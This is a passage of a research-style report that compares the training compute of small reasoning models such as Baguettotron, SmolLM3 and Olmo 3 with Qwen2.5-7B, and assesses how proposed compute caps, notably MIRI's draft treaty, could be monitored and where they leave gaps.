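MobileLLM-R1-950M is still a weak reasoner compared with distilled Qwen models. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, whose base model took about seven times as much compute to train, scored 29.1 on AIME 2024 in the same tests, nearly double MobileLLM-R1-950M's score, although the two tied on LiveCodeBench. MobileLLM-R1-950M also lost some knowledge in reasoning training, as adding mathematics or code to the fine-tuning data tended to lower its MMLU score.

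### Baguettotron and synthetic pretraining

A more radical way to save compute is to replace most or all web text with text written by other models, an approach that Microsoft's phi models made well known. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) summarizes the result for a 1.3B phi model from 2023, trained largely on curated synthetic text. The model reasoned about as well as models several times larger, but still made up facts.

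The French company Pleias pretrained models on only synthetic text. Its dataset, described in *SYNTH* (2025), starts from 50,000 Wikipedia articles on topics that volunteers consider essential for an encyclopedia. Small fine-tuned models turned these articles into questions, reasoning traces and answers. For mathematics, Pleias collected about 3,000 formalized exercises and varied the numbers in them.

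The models that wrote the traces had information that the student didn't, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem, but wrote out the reasoning as if they didn't have it. The student trained on this step-by-step reasoning from the start of pretraining, which makes pretraining and distillation harder to separate. Pleias also found that discarding poor traces generally improved the student, even though this left less data.

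Its main model, Baguettotron, has 321 million parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens. That comes to

$$6 \times (3.21 \times 10^{8}) \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.9 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about 2,000 times less than Qwen2.5-7B took. It is also about as much as DeepSeek used just to fine-tune its 7B student.

Pleias' model card *Baguettotron* describes performance close to that of Qwen3-0.6B on MMLU, GSM8K and HotPotQA, a test of finding and combining facts. Qwen3-0.6B took about 330 times as much pretraining compute. "Close" is imprecise, but even a clearly weaker score would be notable for a model pretrained with so little compute.

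*It's All Training* (2026), a later paper from Pleias, reports that synthetic text also gave better results than filtered web text at equal training compute. This is better evidence for the value of the data than a comparison with Qwen, whose models differ in many other ways. The paper also reports high factual accuracy, but notes that the choice of source articles determines which facts a model memorizes.

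Baguettotron's abilities are correspondingly narrow. SYNTH deliberately excludes program code, and its mathematics is mostly arithmetic and simple word problems. Pleias' announcement reports no results on AIME or any other mathematics competition. Pleias writes that fully synthetic training won't realistically build a "gpt-5 at home", at least for now.

Others have since moved reasoning traces into pretraining too. In 2026, TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released a 0.6B reasoning model that it pretrained directly on long traces. According to TII, the model outperformed larger reasoning models.

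### Whether to count the models that wrote the data

Pleias used fewer than 1,000 H100-hours for the final runs of Baguettotron and a second model, Monad, which has 56 million parameters. The whole project took 20,000 H100-hours, so at least 95% of the chip time went into generating data and running experiments. At 41% utilisation, 20,000 H100-hours would provide about 2.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, slightly more than MobileLLM-R1-950M took. The project probably used much less than that, because generating text uses chips inefficiently.

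The compute used to generate the data can also be estimated from the number of tokens. Pleias mentions generating tens of billions. If the models used had 8 billion parameters, generating 50 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, twice as much as training Baguettotron on the finished dataset.

Baguettotron depends on the pretraining of the models that wrote its training data. Pretraining an 8B model like Qwen3-8B takes 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, over 4,000 times as much as Baguettotron. MobileLLM-R1 similarly depends on a Llama teacher that took 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, 30 times the student's own total.

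The right figure depends on what the developer already has. SYNTH is public, so training a model like Baguettotron today takes only about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. A developer who wants similar data on new subjects also has to run the writers, but can still download them. Only a developer with no access to existing models or their output would have to count the writers' pretraining, and would then need a large amount of compute to produce a model like Baguettotron.

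Once a developer has copied a dataset generated by stronger models, the dataset stays just as useful even if those models are withdrawn. But extending it to new subjects requires running a capable model again.

### Between the smallest models and Qwen

Two openly documented projects used intermediate amounts of compute. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3B model pretrained on 11.2 trillion tokens using about 2.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, just over a quarter of the compute for Qwen2.5-7B. Training took 24 days on 384 H100s, which would cost about $440,000 at $2 per H100-hour. During training, Hugging Face reduced the share of web text from 85% to 63%, doubled the share of code and raised the share of mathematics from 3% to 13%.

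Hugging Face then trained the model for four passes over 35 billion tokens of reasoning traces, which included the OpenThoughts traces. That total of 140 billion tokens is about 11 times as many as in three passes through DeepSeek's fine-tuning set. Hugging Face fine-tuned the model further afterward, partly on traces from Qwen3-32B. The finished model scored 36.7 on AIME 2025 with its reasoning mode on and 9.3 with it off.

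Turning on reasoning raised the model's score on GPQA Diamond's science questions only from 35.7 to 41.7. Training on reasoning traces also damaged the model's ability to handle long documents. Hugging Face repaired this damage by blending in the parameters of an earlier version.

The 32B version of Olmo 3 is larger, but it was trained on much less text than Qwen's models of the same size. The table compares these models on AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen2.5's release. Zhao and colleagues tested the models below 3B, Hugging Face tested SmolLM3, and Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32B models.

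| Model | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 4.2 trillion | 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek's 1.5B student | At least 19 trillion | 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 23.4 |
| SmolLM3, 3B | 11.2 trillion | 2.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 37.0 |
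| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 trillion | 6.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 70.9 |

Olmo 3.1 Think beat DeepSeek's 32B student by 22 points, although its base model was trained with a third of the compute. Much of that lead may come from post-training. DeepSeek stopped after supervised fine-tuning, while the Olmo team then trained its model on pairs of better and worse answers, followed by a long run of reinforcement learning.

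The Olmo model's advantage disappears on tests of knowledge. It scored 57.5 on GPQA, below DeepSeek's student at 61.8 and Qwen3-32B at 67.3. Pretraining on more text still seems to help with science questions, even when a model trained on less can match or beat the others at competition mathematics.

The 7B version of Olmo 3 is the closest in size to the Qwen model behind DeepSeek's 7B student. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives its pretraining as 5.93 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a third as much as Qwen2.5-7B. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that later training on reasoning raised the share of GSM8K problems the model solved on a single try from 56% to 93%. But the base version could already solve at least 94% given 16 tries. For grade-school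 mathematics, a third of Qwen2.5-7B's pretraining compute was therefore enough to supply nearly all the ability that post-training needed.

### How quickly the requirement may fall

Researchers call this kind of saving algorithmic progress: developers find ways to reach the same performance with less training compute. The name is slightly misleading because it covers better data as well as better algorithms. If the compute needed falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it is

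$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

where C<sub>0</sub> is the compute needed at the start. The best-known older estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), puts g at about three.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about six. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. Then they related this score, C<sub>m</sub>, to the model's training compute, F<sub>m</sub>:

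$$C_m = k \log F_m + b$$

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Llama models. Within each generation, the models shared a training recipe and differed mainly in compute. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

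$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The result is very sensitive to k. The estimate is about 4 with the value of k from Llama 2 alone and about 20 with the value from Llama 3.1. Across the three generations, the uncertainty ranges from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Unlike most estimates, this one is meant to include gains from post-training. At the low end, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured only a 1.57-fold rate in direct experiments with small models. The table applies each rate to the 7.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP used for Qwen2.5-7B.

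| Reduction per year | Reduction over three years | Compute for an equivalent model (FLOP) | Days on one H100 at 41% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 21,700 |
| 1.57-fold | 3.9-fold | 2.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5,600 |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 800 |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 100 |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 7.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 22 |

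After three years of threefold annual progress, a single server with eight H100s could train the equivalent of Qwen2.5-7B in 100 days. With sixfold annual progress, it would need less than two weeks. Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, so the three years end in 2027. MobileLLM-R1-950M used slightly less compute than the threefold case requires, but it has far less knowledge than a 7B model, so it doesn't show that progress is ahead of schedule.

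### Why small models may not follow the trend

The estimates of three and six come mainly from models that grew larger every year, and some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing improvements from small models one at a time. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year at most, while the older estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain.

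The biggest improvement was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current models. In small training runs, a modern Transformer was about eight times as efficient as an LSTM. Extrapolating from these runs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the original switch to Transformers increased efficiency about 350-fold at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. That gain and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounted for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

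Qwen2.5-7B is a Transformer, so it already has the largest of these gains. Gundlach and colleagues use a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models to show that the measured rate of improvement depends on the baseline. The series appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold. A rate measured over the past decade may therefore be a poor guide to how much less compute today's models will come to need.

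The evidence for this comes from small models. The largest in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 350-fold figure comes from extending the curves far beyond the tested range. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues had found little sign that improvements depended on scale, but they lacked the data to test this and warned that progress might be faster at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP than at 10<sup>21</sup>.

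Patel and Han's results are broadly consistent with Gundlach and colleagues'. They trained models using different combinations of model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per run, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain, but combining them gave only about a 15-fold gain over the six years. Patel and Han suggest that data quality matters more for small models because they have less capacity to waste on poor text.

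Small reasoning models could still progress rapidly. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because they wanted to measure the effect of each model's own training compute. Yet synthetic data and distillation produced the models that needed the least training compute. *GATE* (2025) notes that compute requirements may fall faster for abilities that some model already has than for new ones, and gives distillation as an example. Qwen2.5-7B's abilities already exist, and many stronger models can now write training data for its successors.

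Most researchers have also had little reason to focus on very small training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting limit on compute could lead developers to find algorithms that make better use of small runs. Future progress would then be greater than past trends imply.

The pretraining requirement will probably fall further for some abilities than for others. Reasoning habits take far less text to teach than facts do, which is why the models in this comparison that used less pretraining compute fall behind first on MMLU and GPQA. The table's sixfold reduction is more plausible for a model that matches Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics than for one that also matches its factual knowledge.

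## How the pretraining compute compares with proposed caps

Pretraining Qwen2.5-7B took about 7.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, just under the level at which a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training. MIRI argues that an AI far smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. The draft aims to stop anyone from building one until researchers know how to do so safely.

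### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft would let anyone train a model below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without asking permission. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, developers would have to submit their code, data and a compute estimate in advance, and could use only training methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft would ban all runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, as well as post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, mainly to prevent large improvements to existing models.

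The draft would separately require any cluster of chips faster than 16 H100s to be in a registered facility that inspectors can visit and monitor. It measures speed in H100-equivalents of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the requirement covers other chips too. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

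MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the draft limits compute even though the concern is what models can do. Nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain the model. Developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, and inspectors can check it by monitoring the chips.

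### Other proposals and existing laws

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, four of which specify compute limits. MIRI's limits are by far the strictest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a critical size, which Koopmanschap and Barten list as 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both require a license for training above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and ban it above 10<sup>27</sup>.

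*A Narrow Path* would also require a license for facilities above 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) and ban those above 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s). Aguirre's limit of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s is also a limit on computing speed, but it applies to running a finished model.

| Proposal or law | Training compute (FLOP) | Effect above that level | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
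| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>22</sup>; 10<sup>24</sup> | Approval and monitoring; ban | Registration above 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10<sup>25</sup> | Ban | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10<sup>25</sup>; 10<sup>27</sup> | License; ban | License above about 100 H100s; ban above about 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10<sup>25</sup>; 10<sup>27</sup> | License; ban | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s for running a model |
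| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Legal duties | None |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Legal duties | None |

The last two rows are laws in force, and their thresholds don't ban anything. The EU's AI Act places requirements on companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). California's law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, counting fine-tuning compute. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes it together with similar laws in New York and Illinois. All three state laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

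Three proposals in the US Congress would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

The proposed treaties are much further from adoption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places international proposals at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage" and notes that they depend on monitoring technology that isn't ready. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement needs political will that governments don't yet have.

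### Where the base models fall

MIRI's is the only training limit in the table that would have affected any of the base models in the earlier estimates. The largest of these models, Qwen2.5-72B, took 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to pretrain, which is below every other limit.

MIRI's ban would have allowed the base models of only three of the six students that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The base models of the 1.5B, 7B and 8B students took less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so their developers could have trained them with the inspectors' approval. The base models of the 14B, 32B and 70B students took between 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the ban would have prohibited them. The best student with a permitted base model scored 55.5 on AIME 2024, and the best one with a prohibited base model scored 72.6.

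With newer methods, a developer could probably train a model that scores above 55.5 while staying within the limit. The 32B version of Olmo 3 exceeded the limit by only about 10%, and its reasoning version beat DeepSeek's 32B student at competition mathematics. Slightly less pretraining would have kept it within the limit, probably with little loss of ability.

Qwen2.5-7B is so close to the limit that its legal status would depend on the counting method. Scher and colleagues define FLOP by the number of operations actually performed, which appears to include any that a training program repeats to save memory. With the whole forward pass repeated, the total would be 8ND:

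$$8 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.8 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.01 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is just over the limit, so the same model trained on the same text could be legal or illegal depending on how its developer managed memory.

Distillation itself uses far less compute than the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP above which post-training would be banned. DeepSeek used at most 5.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to fine-tune its 7B student, less than a hundredth of that limit. The highest estimate for OpenThinker3-7B, 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, is about an eighth of the limit, though a run of that size would need approval.

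### Training time on 16 H100s

The hardware limit restricts how fast a developer can train. The time a run takes is

$$t = \frac{C}{n \times s \times u}$$

where C is the training compute in FLOP, n the number of chips, s the top speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and u the utilisation. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which represents numbers less precisely than 16-bit arithmetic but lets an H100 do about twice as many operations per second. They also assume 50% utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic". A run at the 10<sup>24</sup> limit would then take

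$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times (1.98 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.5} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 730\ \text{days}$$

With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, close to what Ettinger and colleagues achieved with Olmo 3, the same run would take five years. The table applies both sets of assumptions to the base models.

| Base model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 16-bit, 40% utilisation |
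|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron | 3.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 7 hours | 17 hours |
| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 18 days | 44 days |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4 months | 10 months |
| SmolLM3, 3B | 2.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5 months | 1 year |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.5 years | 3.8 years |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.6 years | 4.0 years |
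| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.2 years | 5.5 years |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.0 years | 7.5 years |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7.0 years | 17.5 years |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 16 years | 39 years |

For the larger models, the hardware limit is almost as effective as a ban. A team that began pretraining Qwen2.5-32B on 16 H100s in January 2025 would finish in 2032 at the earliest. Qwen2.5-7B is a borderline case, since a team could train it, but only by running the same machines almost continuously for 18 months to nearly four years.

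Pretraining one of the smallest models, MobileLLM-R1-950M, would take only two to seven weeks on unregistered hardware. A run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level at which approval is required, takes 7.3 days under MIRI's assumptions and 18 days under the slower assumptions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unregistered hardware could therefore carry out some runs that require approval. They accept this because they consider models trained with about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP harmless so far.

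Fine-tuning is quick on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that wouldn't need registration. The s1 run took 26 minutes on a cluster of that size, and fine-tuning DeepSeek's 7B student would take between 9 and 24 hours.

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't let a developer train a larger model under the 10<sup>24</sup> cap, because the draft counts an 8-bit operation in full. The hardware limit, however, counts 16 H100s the same way in either format, although they run faster in 8-bit. It therefore slows 8-bit training only about half as much as 16-bit training, even at equal utilisation.

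### What satellites can find

These times assume that developers obey the 16-chip limit. Catching those who don't requires finding their chips, which is much easier when the facilities are large. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The main clue is cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as facilities get smaller.

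The evidence for that figure is thin, coming from only one open-source program for identifying data centers. The program recognized every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Scher and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. They expect facilities with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may be quite difficult below 100.

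The hardware limit is therefore about 600 times smaller than the facilities that satellites can reliably find. The table shows how much this gap matters. Each range runs from the 8-bit to the 16-bit assumptions.

| Run | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5–3.8 years | 1–2 days |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2–5 years | 1–3 days |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7–17.5 years | 4–10 days |

A facility barely large enough for satellites to detect could pretrain Qwen2.5-32B in less than two weeks. Inspectors would have little chance of noticing and stopping such a run in time, so they have to find the chips before anyone uses them. Satellites can't detect most cluster sizes between 16 and 10,000 chips.

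They could support a much higher training limit. A facility with 10,000 H100s would need four to ten months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so a developer who wanted to finish sooner would have to build a larger facility, which would be easier to detect. MIRI recognizes that higher limits are easier to monitor but gave this little weight because it wanted a limit low enough to be safe. It concedes in its document on the thresholds that 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

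The facility limits in *A Narrow Path* fit the evidence on detection better. It would ban facilities starting at about 10,000 H100s, which is almost exactly the size at which satellites can detect them reliably. It would also require licenses starting at about 100 H100s, but facilities that small, like those at MIRI's limit, are too small for satellites to detect reliably.

To enforce a cap at data centers too small for satellites to detect, Scher and colleagues suggest compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with data center technicians and protection for whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because very few companies make the most advanced chips and their components.

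Koopmanschap and Barten think this tracking would still work under a low limit, because it follows each chip individually. They expect the search for chips already in circulation to fail first. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16 chips. A low hardware limit would therefore work much better if governments began tracking chips before it took effect.

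Spreading training over several sites also weakens any per-site limit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns of this and recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting.

### Whether 16 chips is too strict

Critics of the 16-chip limit can point out that it is far below the scale of the largest training runs. The largest in 2025 used roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. With 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to do that much computation. A cluster of 64 would need 500 years, or 50 if better algorithms cut the requirement tenfold, so a 64-chip limit might seem safe enough.

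But the draft is meant to prevent training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is 500 times less. Under MIRI's assumptions, 64 H100s would reach that level in six months, compared with two years for 16. The choice between 16 and 64 therefore depends mostly on whether 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is the right training limit.

The effect on ordinary research is a more serious concern. A university department with three standard eight-chip servers in one building would have to register them. The department could still use its chips, but it might have to move them to a larger data center and use them remotely. Very few private individuals own this much hardware.

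The approval rule for runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would probably hinder researchers more. Akter and colleagues pretrained four models with about 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each to study reasoning data, and each run would have needed approval from two governments. The missing experiment on 7B models would also need approval, since its smallest run would take 4.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but not for basic research on how models learn.

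A limit that authorities can't enforce could also burden honest developers while doing little about dishonest ones. Scher and colleagues partly accept this. They chose a limit of 16 partly because lower limits would be even harder to enforce, though they say it might have to fall to 8.

### Whether 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is too lax

The opposite worry is that 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP may already be enough to train something dangerous, or soon will be. MIRI doesn't claim to know otherwise. It calls the threshold a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute using the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. MIRI considers DeepSeek-R1 safe in this sense and estimates that it took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the threshold is lower by only a factor of about four.

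Better algorithms could quickly erase that margin. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. MIRI expected its agreement to take effect after one to two years. Even at the lowest rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of three to nine in that time, so a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP might then produce a model at least as capable as R1.

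More recent models strengthen the concern. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Reducing a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run to 10<sup>24</sup> would take a little over four years if the compute needed fell threefold each year, or just over one year if it fell sixtyfold.

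*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's figure is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner than the agreements' designers assumed. A reply points out that the figure covers most of the year's models, so the most capable ones may have used more compute. The figure is worse news for proposals with limits of 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP than for MIRI's, whose limit is at least 100 times lower than the largest of these.

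Scher and colleagues would address algorithmic progress by restricting research that makes training much more efficient and by letting the agreement's technical body lower the thresholds. In an emergency, the body's director could lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree.

The training limit is easy to lower in the text, but the hardware limit would have to fall with it. At threefold annual progress, a cluster limit that starts at the equivalent of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would then have to keep track of individual chips. The draft can therefore last only if its research restrictions work, and Barnett expects those to be hard to verify.

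The limit also leaves out some of the compute a model depends on. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that regulations often ignore distillation and synthetic data. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, which excludes generating text for another model to learn from. Baguettotron would therefore count as 3.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, far below the approval threshold, however much compute went into the models that generated its training data.

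OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Unlike a compute limit, a limit on loss would account for better data and algorithms, since both help a model predict text with less training. But Kaplan notes that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Loss measured at the end of pretraining would also not reflect anything a model learned from distillation afterward. DeepSeek's 7B student would have the same pretraining loss as its base model, even though it is much better at competition mathematics.

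## Whether pretraining becomes the bottleneck for a hidden project

Suppose an agreement like MIRI's is in force, and a group with 16 unregistered H100s tries to build a strong reasoning model in secret. Fine-tuning a 7B model on DeepSeek's traces would take the group a day at most. Pretraining a base model like Qwen2.5-7B on the same chips would take between 18 months and four years. If the group has to do both, pretraining is the bottleneck.

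Distillation takes little compute only because somebody has already trained the base model, and good students need base models that took a lot of compute to train. A cap on pretraining stops developers from training such models, so it should also stop them from distilling good students, even if nobody polices fine-tuning.

The experiments support the first two steps of this argument. The last step is weaker because the cap restricts who can train a new base model, and a hidden project only needs to obtain an existing one. Whether pretraining becomes a bottleneck therefore depends on which weights the project can get.

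### Starting from published weights

Anyone can download Qwen2.5-32B, which took 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to pretrain, without having to repeat that pretraining. Under MIRI's draft agreement, people could keep using any model made before the agreement, however much compute it took, and could train it further with up to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, as MIRI explains in its document on the thresholds. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were between 50 and 100 models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in mid-2025. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using those with open weights (published parameters that anyone can download), but feasible to prevent large modifications.

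Under this exemption, anyone could still distill into the base models used for DeepSeek's three largest students. Those base models exceed the limit for new training runs, but they already exist.

The open models available in late 2026 are far stronger than the ones DeepSeek used. The best is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a three-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best American one is Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, about 55 billion of them active.

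*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on a common index. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models probably lag further behind the best models that exist.

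Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi placed K3.1 Pro's predecessor at least four months behind, and more likely six, arguing that benchmarks overstate its ability. The blogger also judged Kimi K3's pretraining to be further behind than its post-training. If so, the open base models lag more than the finished models' scores suggest.

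Further training of an existing model can still narrow the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its own.

### What the exemption allows

The 6ND rule converts the draft's limits into tokens of further training.

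| Existing model | Parameters counted | Tokens at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the most without approval | Tokens at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the post-training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 240 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32B | 52 billion | 520 billion |
| Amazon Ergo | 55B active | 30 billion | 300 billion |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 24 billion | 240 billion |

DeepSeek trained each student on at most 12.9 billion tokens. It could therefore have distilled all six students without approval. With approval, it could have used 18 times as many tokens for the 70B student and 185 times as many for the 7B student.

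Memory is a tighter constraint for the largest models. The current draft also requires registration for any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 1,500 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, so an unregistered cluster couldn't hold it. Updating every parameter of a model takes much more memory than running it, typically about 16 bytes per parameter, or roughly 510 gigabytes for a 32B model and 18,000 for Ergo. The memory rule therefore obstructs full fine-tuning of the largest open models, but not of the 7B to 32B models that most distillation experiments use.

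Pretraining is not a bottleneck for a project that wants a good small reasoning model, as long as these weights remain available. Surpassing the best open models is harder. All six of DeepSeek's students scored below R1 on AIME 2024, and a student trained on an open teacher's traces would probably also fall short of its teacher. To go further, the project would need a better teacher, a lot of reinforcement learning or a stronger base model.

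### Adding knowledge to an existing model

An available base model may know too little about the project's subject. Reasoning traces do little to fix this, since they teach procedures much more efficiently than facts. Continued pretraining on new text, the method that produced Qwen2.5-Math, can supply the facts. The weight updates are usually smaller than in the original pretraining, to keep the model from losing what it already knows.

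*Domyn-Small*, by Angarano, Bertolotti and colleagues at Domyn, gives unusually complete figures for this. The company wanted a reasoning model that European banks, manufacturers and public bodies could run on their own hardware. It already had Italia 10B, which it had trained on about 9 trillion tokens in 2024, and chose to extend that model instead of pretraining a new one.

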